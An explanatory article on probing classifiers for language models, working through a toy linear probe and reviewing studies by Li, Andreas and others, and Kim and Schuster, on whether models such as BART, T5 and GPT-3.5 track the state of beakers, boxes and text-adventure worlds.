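# Probing language models: how, where and how well information is encoded

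## What is a probe, and what does it mean for a model to encode something?

Probing is a method for studying what information a neural network holds in its internal states. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at such a list whether it records, say, that a word is a verb. To find out, a researcher collects texts in which each word is already labeled as a verb or not, runs the model on them, saves the numbers, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict the labels from the numbers alone. If the probe's predictions are also accurate on texts it wasn't trained on, the numbers contain information about which words are verbs.

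Probing took shape around 2015 and became the usual method in its field. In *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 160 studies, published from 2018 to 2024, of what language models have learned about language. Roughly three quarters of the studies used probes. There is less agreement about what a good probe score shows, partly because researchers use the word "encode" for several different claims.

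### Tokens, layers and representations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words (such as the ending "-ing") or punctuation marks. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer takes in one vector per token, uses a component called attention to mix in information from other tokens' vectors, and outputs one vector per token. BERT, which about three quarters of the reviewed studies examined, has 12 layers in its common version.

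A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation, or activation, at that layer. A 12-layer model processing ten tokens produces 120 representations, not counting the starting vectors, and a probe can take any of them as input.

Older systems, such as word2vec (2013), used only the lookup table. Each word had a single "static" vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant a riverbank or a financial institution. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) counts this among the main limitations that later models overcame.

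The type of transformer determines how much of the context a token's representation can reflect. In an encoder, such as BERT, each token can attend to the whole text. In a decoder, the type behind the GPT models and most chatbots, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because a decoder learns by predicting the next token and later text would give away the answer. (Some models combine the two, using an encoder to process the input and a decoder to write the output.) In "They put the letters away yesterday", "put" is in the past tense, while in "They put the letters away every evening" it is in the present. An encoder's vector for "put" can differ between the two sentences, but a decoder's is identical in both, so no probe could determine the tense from it. A researcher would have to probe a later token.

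### A probing experiment, step by step

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, set out a notation for probing. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$. Its weights, learned earlier from an original dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$, stay fixed. Its representation of $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. A second dataset, $\mathcal{D}_P$, pairs inputs with labels $z$ for the property of interest. In Belinkov's example, $f$ classifies the sentiment of a text, while $z$ is the part of speech of a word. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a prediction $\hat{z}$.

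The researcher splits $\mathcal{D}_P$ into a training set and a test set. An optimiser adjusts the weights of $g$ so that its predictions match the training labels as closely as possible. The researcher then scores $g$ on the test set, because a probe with enough weights can memorise its training labels. $f$ stays fixed throughout, so a good score can't reflect something $f$ learned during the experiment. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers, because they take readings at many places in the model at once without changing it.

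Belinkov writes the score as $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$, a function of the probe $g$, the model $f$, the text $\mathcal{D}_O$ used to train the model, and the labelled examples $\mathcal{D}_P$ used for probing. A surprising score can come from any of the four.

### A linear probe by hand

The simplest probe in common use is linear. It scores each label with a weighted sum of the entries of the vector $h$ plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Alain and Bengio write this as $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $W$ holds the weights and $b$ the constants.

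Suppose that representations had only two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and that the property is the tense of a verb. There are two training examples: a past-tense verb at $(3, 1)$ and a present-tense verb at $(1, 3)$. All weights start at zero, so both labels score 0 and softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. The standard training rule adds to each label's weights, for every example, the vector multiplied by the difference between the right probability (1 or 0) and the current one. With a step size of 1, the weights for "past" become

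$$0.5 \cdot (3, 1) - 0.5 \cdot (1, 3) = (1, -1).$$

The weights for "present" come out with the signs reversed, as $(-1, 1)$, and the constants stay at zero because the two examples cancel. After one step, then, the score for "past" is $h_1 - h_2$ and the score for "present" is $h_2 - h_1$. The first training verb now scores 2 against −2, and its probability of being past tense has risen from 0.5 to 0.98. Real training repeats such steps many times, but this probe already works well enough to test on five new verbs:

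| Verb | Representation | Score for "past" | Score for "present" | Prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jumped | (2.5, 0.5) | 2 | −2 | past | past |
| wrote | (2, 1) | 1 | −1 | past | past |
| spoke | (4, 3) | 1 | −1 | past | past |
| put (yesterday) | (1, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | present | past |
| sings | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | present | present |

The probe divides the plane along the line $h_1 = h_2$, with "past" on one side and "present" on the other. The vector for "put" lies on the wrong side.

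Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here four out of five, or 80%. Chance level is the average accuracy of guessing labels at random, which is 50% with two labels. Although 80% is well above chance, a rule that ignored the vectors and always answered "past" would score the same, because four of the five test verbs are in the past tense. This is the majority-class score, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. On unbalanced data, it is much harder to beat than chance.

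Always choosing the most common class can be right much more often than guessing at random. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, used probes to sort sentences into eight classes by length. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, while always choosing the most common class was right 20.1% of the time. The difference was more extreme in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015), which used static word vectors to predict yes-or-no facts about cities, such as whether a city lies in a particular county. The probe was right 99% of the time, but always giving the more common answer was right 97% of the time and never identified a true fact, because almost every such fact is false of almost every city.

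We also cannot rank properties by their probe scores. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed wav2vec2, a model of speech. Their probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, averaged over the labels so that common ones did not dominate. Shen and colleagues point out that this gap does not establish that the model's vectors have more to do with who is talking than with what sounds they make, because the two tasks have different labels and the scores share no common scale.

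### Where the method came from

Two early papers of this kind appeared at the same conference in 2015, one by Gupta and colleagues and the other by Köhn. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained linear classifiers on static word vectors in seven languages to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense. Until then, researchers had mostly judged word vectors on a narrow set of tasks, chiefly whether words with related meanings had similar vectors, and mostly in English. The other approach was to plug the vectors into a larger system, such as a parser, and see whether it improved, but this gave little insight into how the vectors were structured. Köhn also estimated the highest accuracy any probe could reach. A static vector cannot distinguish the past "put" from the present one, so the best a probe could do was give each word its most frequent label. Probes trained on the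 better vectors came close to that accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues found that their probes predicted countries' telephone calling codes well but did worse than the baseline on countries' numeric ISO codes. Calling codes follow geography, which shapes how people write about a country, while ISO codes run roughly in alphabetical order. The calling-code probe had presumably picked up location. This was an early sign that a probe can predict one property by detecting another that correlates with it, which remains a problem for the method.

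In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight moved from word vectors to the hidden states of a translation system, to find out how much syntax it had learned without built-in grammar. That year Alain and Bengio applied the same idea to image classifiers, and Adi and colleagues applied it to vectors that represent whole sentences. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) assembled ten probing tasks and tightened the controls. They made the labels in each task equally common. In the tense task, they tested the probe on verb forms it had not seen in training, so memorising a list of verbs would not help.

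### Present, decodable, used

When one of these papers concludes that a model "encodes" tense, the conclusion could mean that information about tense is present in the representations, that a certain kind of probe can extract it, or that the model relies on it.

The weakest claim is presence, which means that the vector and the property have positive mutual information, so knowing the vector reduces one's uncertainty about the property. By the data processing inequality, processing an input never adds information about it, so the raw text contains at least as much information about a sentence's grammar as any layer does. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains all the information in the photograph, but a person could recognize the lion only in the photograph.

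Layers can make information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio applied linear probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training, when its weights were still random. Random weights cannot add information about which digit is in the image, but the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% across the network's layers.

A property is *decodable* if a stated kind of probe can predict it on unseen examples. The claim must specify the kind of probe, as an experiment by Conneau and colleagues shows. They trained some of their networks as autoencoders, which compress a sentence into one vector and then rebuild the sentence from it, so the vector should contain the words. Yet a small neural network trained to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained succeeded on only 17% to 23% of these vectors, compared with 92% for a plain average of word vectors. Conneau and colleagues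 suggest that the autoencoders store the words in a complicated form that the probe could not easily read. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent. Adi and colleagues make a similar qualification when they say that a property no classifier can predict is not encoded, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way".

A probe's score does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with that information. Adi and colleagues found a similar case in practice. Their probes predicted sentence length from a plain average of word vectors with 45% to 65% accuracy, though averaging is not designed to preserve length. The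 main reason seems to be that word vectors scatter around zero, so averaging more of them produces a shorter vector, and the probe can infer the number of words from the vector's size. To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the output changes.

### Structure, meaning and three questions

Researchers mostly probe for properties of syntax and meaning. Of the 160 studies that López-Otal and colleagues reviewed, 113 dealt with syntax and 82 with meaning, including some that dealt with both.

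A structural property is a relation among the words of a sentence. In "The keys to the old chest are rusty", the words "chest" and "are" are adjacent. In one common style of syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, they are three links apart, because "chest" depends on "to", "to" on "keys", and "keys" on "are". A probe for structure might have to recover that distance.

Semantic properties concern what the text describes. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, give the example of a chest that holds only a key. After the sentence "You pick up the key", the chest is empty, although the text never mentions that. If the chest had also held an apple, the sentence would have the same syntax tree, but the chest would not be empty. Some properties are harder to classify. Conneau and colleagues classified tense as semantic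 but admitted that the boundary was somewhat arbitrary.

For any property of either sort, Li and colleagues ask *how* the model encodes it, and in particular whether the encoding is linear, so that a weighted sum is enough to read it. They also ask *where* the property is encoded, whether in particular tokens or across all of them, and *how well*, which they judge by whether a probe can recover it better than chance, or perfectly.

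## How did one study ask all three questions at once?

Li and colleagues asked how, where and how well language models encode single propositions, which are statements such as "the chest is empty" that are true or false of the world a text describes. The question of how covers both whether the encoding is linear and which features it uses. Earlier probing of meaning had mostly looked for information within the sentence. For example, a probe might test whether a model's vectors for "You pick up the key" encode that the key is the thing picked up. Li and colleagues also wanted to know whether the vectors encode that the chest is now empty.

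### Information states

The study drew on dynamic semantics to define what the probe should recover. This branch of linguistics treats the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to what a listener knows. A *situation* is a complete description of a world, in which every proposition about every object is either true or false. A text rarely describes a world completely, but it rules out some situations. The set of situations still compatible with the text is its *information state*.

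Suppose a world has a chest, a key and an apple, and consider three propositions: the chest contains the key, the chest contains the apple, and someone has eaten the apple. If every combination were possible, there would be $2^3 = 8$ situations. The sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key" rules out six of them. In both remaining situations the key is in the chest and the apple is not, but someone has eaten the apple in only one. The first proposition is therefore true, the second is false even though the sentence doesn't mention the apple, and the third is unknown. In general, a proposition $\phi$ gets the label $T$ if it holds in every remaining situation, $F$ if it holds in none, and $?$ if it holds in only some.

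### The texts and the models

The study drew texts with known labels from two sources. One, Alchemy, consists of instructions that people wrote for draining, pouring and mixing seven beakers of coloured liquid, with 3,657 sequences for training and 245 for evaluation. Li and colleagues put a description of the starting contents before each sequence ("The first beaker has 2 green, ..."). The text therefore determines what every beaker holds, so no proposition about their contents is unknown.

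TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player walks between rooms, opens containers and picks things up. Li and colleagues used 4,000 playthroughs of 79 game worlds for training and 500 playthroughs of nine other worlds for evaluation. Some propositions in these games are unknown, because a player who has never tried the old key in the door can't tell whether it fits. The game engine lists what is true, not what a reader could know, so Li and colleagues trained a separate language model to predict the facts from the transcript and labelled a proposition unknown wherever that model had low confidence. Some of the TextWorld labels therefore depend on another model's confidence.

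The study used BART, with 139 million weights, and T5, with 220 million. Both models combine an encoder with a decoder and had already learned from large collections of ordinary text (pretraining). Li and colleagues then trained them further (fine-tuning) on one of the two datasets, to write the next instruction in Alchemy or the next action and the game's response in TextWorld. Neither stage included labels for the state of the world. After fine-tuning, the researchers froze the encoder and trained probes on its output vectors.

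### One beaker, three parts

Suppose an Alchemy text opens with a third beaker that "has 4 blue" and ends with "Drain 2 from beaker 3". The beaker now holds two units of blue liquid, a fact that appears nowhere in the text. The probe should label the proposition has-2-blue(beaker 3) true and every conflicting description of that beaker false. It does this in three parts.

The *proposition embedder* turns the proposition into a vector. It writes the proposition as a sentence, "the third beaker has 2 blue", runs the sentence through the same encoder $E$, and averages the vectors of its tokens:

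$$\text{embed}(\phi) = \text{mean}(E(\text{NL}(\phi))),$$

where $\text{NL}(\phi)$ is the sentence for $\phi$.

The *localizer* selects which tokens of the original text to read. For this beaker, it takes the eight tokens of the opening description ("the", "third", "be", "aker", "has", "4", "blue" and a comma) and averages their vectors into one vector, $h$. These words describe the beaker's initial contents, but every token in an encoder can attend to the whole text, so the vector for "blue" can also reflect the later instruction to drain.

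The *classifier* compares the two. It multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$, adds a vector $b$, and takes the dot product of the result with the embedding of each candidate proposition. The candidate with the highest score is labelled true:

$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\max_{\phi} \; \text{embed}(\phi) \cdot (Wh + b).$$

Suppose, using made-up two-entry vectors, that $Wh + b$ is $(1, 2)$ and the embeddings of "4 blue", "2 blue" and "empty" are $(2, 0)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The scores are 2, 5 and 1, so the probe correctly outputs "2 blue". Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. In *Baked-in State Probing*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) counted 210 possible states for a beaker in this setup, so a random guess would be right less than 0.5% of the time.

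The TextWorld probe differs in its localizer and classifier. The localizer averages over every mention of an object, or of both objects if the proposition is a relation such as "the key is in the chest". The classifier takes one proposition at a time and gives it three scores, for true, false and unknown.

Li and colleagues match each part of the probe to a question: the embedder to how, the localizer to where, and the classifier to how well. The match is loose, because how also depends on the classifier, which applies $W$ to the model's vectors and so determines whether the readout is linear. The embedder determines what those vectors are compared with. In one variant, they replaced the sentence "the third beaker has 2 blue" with a list of numbers for the beaker's position and the amount of each colour, and trained a small neural network to turn the list into an embedding. The probe's accuracy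 on BART fell from 75.0% of beakers to 45.7%. They concluded that the encoding is linear relative to the model's own sentence vectors but not relative to features a person would choose. However, a large enough network could in principle have learned to reproduce the sentence vectors, so the drop may partly reflect how hard the variant was to train.

The probe's score also depends on the classifier's power. Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from the same encoder vectors. It got every beaker right in 53.5% of cases, while the linear probe did so in 7.55%. On an encoder with random weights, the decoder scored 0%. Some of the state may therefore be in BART's vectors in a form that no linear probe can extract, but a decoder is also powerful enough to compute some of the answer itself.

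### What the probes recovered

The study reports two scores. Entity exact match is the share of entities (a beaker, or an object or pair of objects in TextWorld) for which every label is correct. State exact match is the share of texts for which every label of every entity is correct, so an error on one of seven beakers makes the whole state count as wrong.

For comparison, Li and colleagues used two rules that need no model. "No change" predicts that everything stays as it was at the start, and "no LM" always predicts an entity's most frequent final state. They also probed models without fine-tuning, models without pretraining, and untrained models with random weights.

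| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART without fine-tuning | 69.3% | 1.1% | 91.1% | 23.2% |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuning without pretraining (best model) | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
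| Random weights (best model) | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| No change | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| No LM | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The Alchemy result looks more or less impressive depending on the metric. T5 gets 75.5% of individual beakers right, compared with 62.7% for a baseline that leaves every beaker unchanged. The baseline does so well because an instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers. On whole states, T5 gets 14.3% right and the baseline gets 0%.

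If a probe's errors were independent across beakers, an accuracy of 75.5% per beaker would give $0.755^7 \approx 14\%$ of whole states, so T5's per-beaker and whole-state scores describe much the same performance. Predicting no change could hardly have scored above 0% on whole states, because an instruction nearly always alters at least one beaker. The altered models are a better comparison for whole states, and T5 is still well ahead of their 0.4% and 1.5%.

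An error analysis of BART explains more of the entity score. The probe was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers whose contents stayed the same and 44.6% of those whose contents changed. Since 62.7% stayed the same, the overall accuracy is

$$0.627 \times 86.7\% + 0.373 \times 55.4\% = 75.0\%.$$

A baseline that always predicts no change would score 100% on the unchanged beakers and 0% on the others. The probe's 12-point lead is thus a large gain on changed beakers minus a smaller loss on unchanged ones. The gain is less impressive because Kim and Schuster (2023) later found, in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, that the probe was almost never right about a changed beaker that still held liquid. The original error analysis had hinted at this, since the probe's wrong answers were "empty" 63.2% of the time and the initial contents the rest of the time. Its error rate also rose from 11.3% after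 one instruction to 33.4% after four.

In TextWorld the probes beat the stronger of the two simple rules by a larger margin. For T5 the margin was 15 points on entities and 44 on whole states. The BART probe was weakest on geography, mislabelling 11.8% of propositions such as "the kitchen is east of the bedroom", but only 1.2% of those about what was inside what and 0.04% of those about what was open. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a text often says directly that the player puts a key in a drawer, while the position of a room has to be inferred from the player's movements.

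They also conclude that most of this comes from pretraining. The entity scores support that conclusion, since T5 loses only 1.4 points on Alchemy without fine-tuning, while a model without pretraining does no better than the no-change rule. The whole-state scores on Alchemy are less clear, since BART without fine-tuning gets 1.1% of states right and the best model without pretraining gets 1.5%.

Word matching may contribute to the probes' scores but can't account for all of them. The embedder turns each proposition into an English sentence, which may share words with the text. In Alchemy, a true proposition repeats the opening description only if the beaker hasn't changed, so the no-change rule already measures what word matching could achieve. In TextWorld, "You close the chest" shares a word with "the chest is closed", but it also makes "the chest is open" false, with no such overlap. Only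 about half of the actions share words with any proposition.

### Moving the localizer

To find out where the state is encoded, Li and colleagues changed which tokens the probe read and kept the rest of it the same. In Alchemy, they trained a separate probe for each token in a beaker's opening description, and for the same tokens in other beakers' descriptions. For example, the probe for "has" in the next beaker's description had to predict the third beaker's final contents from "has" in "the fourth beaker has 2 red".

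The most informative token was the colour word of the right beaker. In slides presented in 2021, Li and colleagues report that this token alone gave an accuracy of 74.3% for BART and 67.9% for T5. The amount came next for BART, at 68.6%, and nearly matched the colour word for T5, at 66.7%. The two halves of the word "beaker" gave only 41% to 42%, well below the no-change rule. The colour word of the next beaker gave 34.5% for BART and 32.9% for T5, barely above the no-LM rule's 32.4%.

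The two models seem to differ when these numbers are compared with the main results. For BART, averaging all eight tokens gives 75.0%, barely better than the colour word alone. For T5, the average is almost eight points better than the colour word, so its information seems to be spread over several tokens of the description. The type of text also made a difference for BART, whose information about a beaker was spread more widely within the beaker's description, though still confined to it, when Li and colleagues used instructions generated from fixed templates.

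The results for TextWorld were different. Its texts don't have such regular slots, so Li and colleagues shuffled the objects instead and had the probe predict one object's state from the mentions of another. For example, it had to predict whether the chest is open from the words "old key". They tested only pairs in which both objects were mentioned in the text, and reran the main probe on the same set.

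| Tokens read in TextWorld | BART, entities | BART, whole states | T5, entities | T5, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right object | 91.3% | 50.2% | 94.6% | 53.8% |
| A different object | 88.9% | 50.2% | 93.2% | 50.4% |

Reading from the wrong object lowers the score by between 0 and 3.4 points. Li and colleagues conclude that an entity's state is "(roughly) localized" to its mentions, to a degree that depends on the data and the model. That is fair for Alchemy, but the shuffled probe suggests otherwise for TextWorld, where information about the chest is nearly as easy to read from the key. They liken the shuffled tests to control tasks, which check how well a probe can do on labels unrelated to the property. By that standard too, the TextWorld result is a reason for caution.

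The probe's accuracy depended somewhat on which mention of an object it read. With T5, it recovered 58.6% of whole TextWorld states from the last mention alone, 53.8% from the average of all mentions and 51.5% from the first mention. With BART, it recovered 55.1% from the last mention and 49.6% from the first. The gap might have been larger in a decoder, where the first mention can't reflect anything that happens afterwards, as Andreas (2024) noted in the talk *Language Models as World Models*. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that decoders instead gather the relevant facts at the last token, once the text makes clear what the question is.

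Relations raise a further problem for the localizer, because a relation such as "the key is in the chest" involves two objects. For T5, the probe recovered all the relations in a text 55.5% of the time when it used the mentions of just one object, and 54.4% when it used both. For BART, using one object was worse, at 41.4% against 49.6%, but still far above the 21.9% for a model with random weights. So each object's vectors contain some information about its relations to other objects.

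### Emptying two beakers

All of these results concern what a probe can decode. To test whether the model's output depends on the same vectors, Li and colleagues built an encoding that no text had produced. They started with two Alchemy texts that both opened with two units of green liquid in beaker 1, two of red in beaker 2 and one of green in beaker 3. The next instruction was to drain both units from beaker 1 in one text, and both from beaker 2 in the other.

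They encoded both texts. In the encoding of the text that empties beaker 1, they replaced the vectors for the opening description of beaker 2 with the corresponding vectors from the other text. If the vectors for a beaker's description encode its current state, the spliced encoding should represent a world in which both beakers are empty. The decoder should then write an instruction that leaves both alone, because nobody can pour from, drain or mix an empty beaker. For this experiment they used template-generated text, so that a program could check each continuation.

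| Encoding given to the decoder | Consistent with beaker 1 empty (BART / T5) | Consistent with beaker 2 empty (BART / T5) | Consistent with both empty (BART / T5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that drains beaker 1 | 96.2% / 93.0% | 21.6% / 40.8% | 20.4% / 37.9% |
| Text that drains beaker 2 | 24.1% / 37.9% | 87.7% / 87.2% | 16.1% / 29.1% |
| Spliced | 86.7% / 86.8% | 64.8% / 84.5% | 57.7% / 75.4% |

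The splice raised the share of continuations consistent with both beakers being empty to 57.7% for BART and 75.4% for T5, roughly two to three times the share for the original text that drains beaker 1. In T5, the splice worked almost as well as a real instruction to drain beaker 2, with 84.5% of continuations consistent with an empty beaker 2, against 87.2% for the instruction. In BART it worked less well, with 64.8% against 87.7%. Perhaps BART tracks beaker 2 partly through tokens outside that beaker's opening description, such as those of the instruction, which was still to drain beaker 1.

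This is good evidence about where the state is, because replacing the vectors of a few tokens changed the output in the predicted way. It is weaker evidence about how the model encodes the state, because the splice replaced entire vectors and so can't show that the decoder relies on the particular weighted sums that the linear probe computes. Andreas later called the splice a very crude version of the experiment.

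It also doesn't establish that the models reliably use the state. Toshniwal and colleagues fine-tuned BART on Alchemy in the same way and had it choose the most probable next instruction from a list of candidates, some of which were impossible to carry out. It chose a possible one 48% of the time, compared with about 46% for random choice. The two findings can both be right because Li and colleagues checked only whether the model avoided beakers that a simple templated instruction had just emptied, whereas Toshniwal and colleagues checked whether the chosen instruction was possible given the whole state.

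### The limits the authors acknowledged

Li and colleagues were cautious about their findings. The main probe recovered complete states at most 53.8% of the time, in worlds with only a handful of objects that most people would find very simple. When it failed, they couldn't tell whether the model had failed to track the state or the probe was too weak to read it. The intervention also didn't establish whether mistakes in a model's writing come from mistakes in its representation of the state. A later MIT master's thesis, *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations in Neural Language Models*, describes using labelled states as extra training material. In some cases, 500 labelled states improved coherence as much as 1,000 to 9,000 ordinary training examples, which suggests that at least some incoherent output comes from poor state tracking.

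In 2024 Andreas also conceded much of a more deflationary account, in which the vectors for an object only accumulate what the text has said about it and what follows from that. A model could predict many empty beakers just by recording which ones the text said had been emptied. Researchers had tried simple rules of this kind, and none matched the probe's accuracy, though some came close.

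## Do language models track the state of what they read about?

A probe that gets three quarters of the beakers right may only be doing well on those whose state can be determined without tracking. Kim and Schuster checked this by sorting the Alchemy beakers by what had happened to them. For the 62.7% that still had their initial contents, the opening description was enough. Another 24.9% had started with liquid and ended up empty, which can be determined from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" alone. Kim and Schuster call both kinds, 87.6% of the data, trivial. Only the remaining 12.4%, whose contents changed without disappearing, require combining the description with the instructions.

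The probe was right about 86.8% of the trivial beakers and 3.1% of the others. Its overall accuracy was therefore

$$0.876 \times 86.8\% + 0.124 \times 3.1\% = 76.0\% + 0.4\% \approx 76\%,$$

in line with the original result. Less than half a point of the 76 comes from beakers that need tracking. The breakdown also explains how the BART probe could be right about 55.4% of the beakers that changed, since two thirds of those had simply become empty.

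Kim and Schuster found similar problems in the other two experiments. Many TextWorld facts never vary (the chest drawer is in the bedroom in every game), and a rule that gives the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5%, against 96.9% for the T5 probe. In the splicing experiment, the borrowed vectors always came from a text in which the beaker was drained completely. The experiment therefore shows that the word "drain" affects the vectors for the right beaker, but not that those vectors encode whatever the beaker holds.

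The behavioural evidence on Alchemy was no better, since BART had chosen possible next instructions about as often as random choice would. Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, showed that BART could learn to do better. A version that learned to write out the current state as a separate task got the whole state right 57.8% of the time and picked a possible instruction 70% of the time, up from 48%. Another version, which sometimes had to write the state just before the next instruction, got the state right less often (49.3%) but picked a possible instruction more often (74%).

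### Seven boxes

The 3.1% could mean that the model doesn't track anything, or that the test is poor, since Alchemy also requires arithmetic and some knowledge of how colours mix. Kim and Schuster therefore built a simpler task with fewer shortcuts, and tested what models write rather than what a probe can decode.

Each text describes seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, then lists up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one, or move one between boxes. It ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 3 contains", and the model must list exactly the objects in that box. Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 scenarios and asked about every box at the start and after each operation, giving $7 \times 13 = 91$ questions per scenario.

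Most of the design choices block a particular shortcut. The objects are in random boxes, so it doesn't help to know that eggs often end up in bowls. No operation empties a box outright. No opening description in the test set is just a training description with the object names swapped. In one variant, the examples and the test texts share almost no words. The baseline is fairly strong because it picks up to three objects at random from the clauses that mention the box. Kim and Schuster report accuracy separately for each number of operations that affected a box, so that the many unchanged boxes can't hide failures on the rest.

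GPT-3 (175 billion weights) and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the opening description, so they were usually right about unchanged boxes and almost always wrong about changed ones. Of the four models in the main comparison, only text-davinci-003, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, consistently beat the baseline on changed boxes. After seven changes to a box, it still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. It did worse on operations that don't name the objects, such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", and came close to the baseline as operations accumulated. GPT-4 did considerably better on every version, though its accuracy also declined with more operations.

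After fine-tuning, T5 was nearly perfect on texts of the same format. When the training texts had at most two operations, it still got more than 45% of the longer texts right, but when the longer texts also used new wording, it did no better than the baseline. A T5 that started from random weights learned to do little more than answer that the box was empty, so pretraining helps even when the ability appears only after fine-tuning.

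### The effect of code

All of the GPT-3.5 models, including one that had no training on human feedback, beat the GPT-3 models. The GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of computer code, and Kim and Schuster suggested that this was responsible, because writing correct code requires keeping track of the values of variables. OpenAI had published too little about its models to check this.

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested the idea on pairs of open models, one of which was a copy of the other trained further on code. The code-trained model was consistently better on boxes whose contents had changed for Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion weights, and for DeepSeek with 7 billion. The gains were small for the 7-billion Llama 2 and for Gemma, and neither model in those pairs beat the baseline on boxes with several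 changes. DeepSeek's version had trained on 2 trillion more tokens of code and Llama's on 500 billion, so the amount of code may matter as well as model size.

Extra training on mathematics helped little. An early Llama model with 7 billion weights answered correctly for 97.9% of unchanged boxes and 4.3% of changed ones. After fine-tuning on arithmetic, it answered correctly for 89.3% and 5.9%. The mathematics datasets were often far smaller than the code datasets, though, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two subjects. The best result on changed boxes, 64.9%, came from a model with 70 billion weights trained on both code and instructions.

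### State on request

A model that correctly lists the contents of a box may have updated a record of all seven boxes as it read, or it may have worked out the answer only when asked. *WMIP* (2026) notes that final answers cannot show whether a model maintains a state or recomputes it. Probes can help distinguish the two, and Tang and colleagues used them on a version of the boxes task, mainly with CodeLlama-13B, one of the code-trained models from the earlier comparison.

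They read the vector of the last token before the answer, the word "the" in "Box 1 contains the". Suppose, with fewer boxes than in the real texts, that a key is in Box 0, an apple in Box 1 and a coin in Box 2, and that the text then puts a watch into Box 1 and removes the coin. Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes, with one probe in each set for each of 100 possible objects:

- A *global* probe predicts which of the seven boxes holds the object, or that none does. It should place the key in Box 0, the apple and watch in Box 1, and the coin nowhere.
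- A *local* probe predicts whether the object is in the box the question asks about. It should answer yes for the apple and the watch only.
- A *mention* probe predicts whether the text has named the object at all. It should answer yes for all four.

Most of the 100 objects don't occur in a given text, so a probe can score well by always answering "not present". Tang and colleagues therefore also report a non-trivial accuracy, which counts only objects that the text mentions. On this measure, the global probes stayed below 0.3 at every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes came close to 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes were also accurate. The last token therefore carries information about which objects the text has mentioned and which are in the queried box, but little that a linear probe can use about where the other objects are. The pattern was the same for Llama-3.1-70B.

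The local score overstates how well the probes work. Most of the objects in a text are not in the queried box, so a probe can raise even its non-trivial accuracy by answering no. Precision and recall are more informative. At the last token, 57% of the objects that the local probes placed in the box were really there (precision), and the probes found 63% of the objects that were there (recall). Two tokens earlier, at the box number in the question, accuracy was still 77%, but precision was only 9% and recall 36%. Probes at the box numbers in the operations had 88% accuracy, but only 13% precision and 29% recall. Precision and recall therefore confirm the sharp rise at the last token, and this rise is better evidence than the 0.9 score that the model gathers the contents of a box only once the question is clear.

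Tang and colleagues also asked whether the model works through the operations in order, from layer to layer. Earlier states of the box were most readable in about the same layers as the final state, and with lower accuracy. One would expect this if the model combined all the operations at once, whereas if it worked in order, the contents before the last operation should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), by contrast, Li, Guo and Andreas found that models trained to follow a series of rearrangements combined them in stages. Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the texts. In the boxes task every operation names its object, so a model can pick out the relevant objects without following the sequence.

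The probes read models that had seen no worked examples, and a well-prompted model might hold more of the global state than these probes found. Without examples, CodeLlama-13B rarely gave a complete answer. After a single change to a non-empty box, it was exactly right 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B scored between 26% and 56%, depending on the number of changes, but two worked examples raised this to between 57% and 91%. Tang and colleagues found signs that worked examples can change how a model handles removals.

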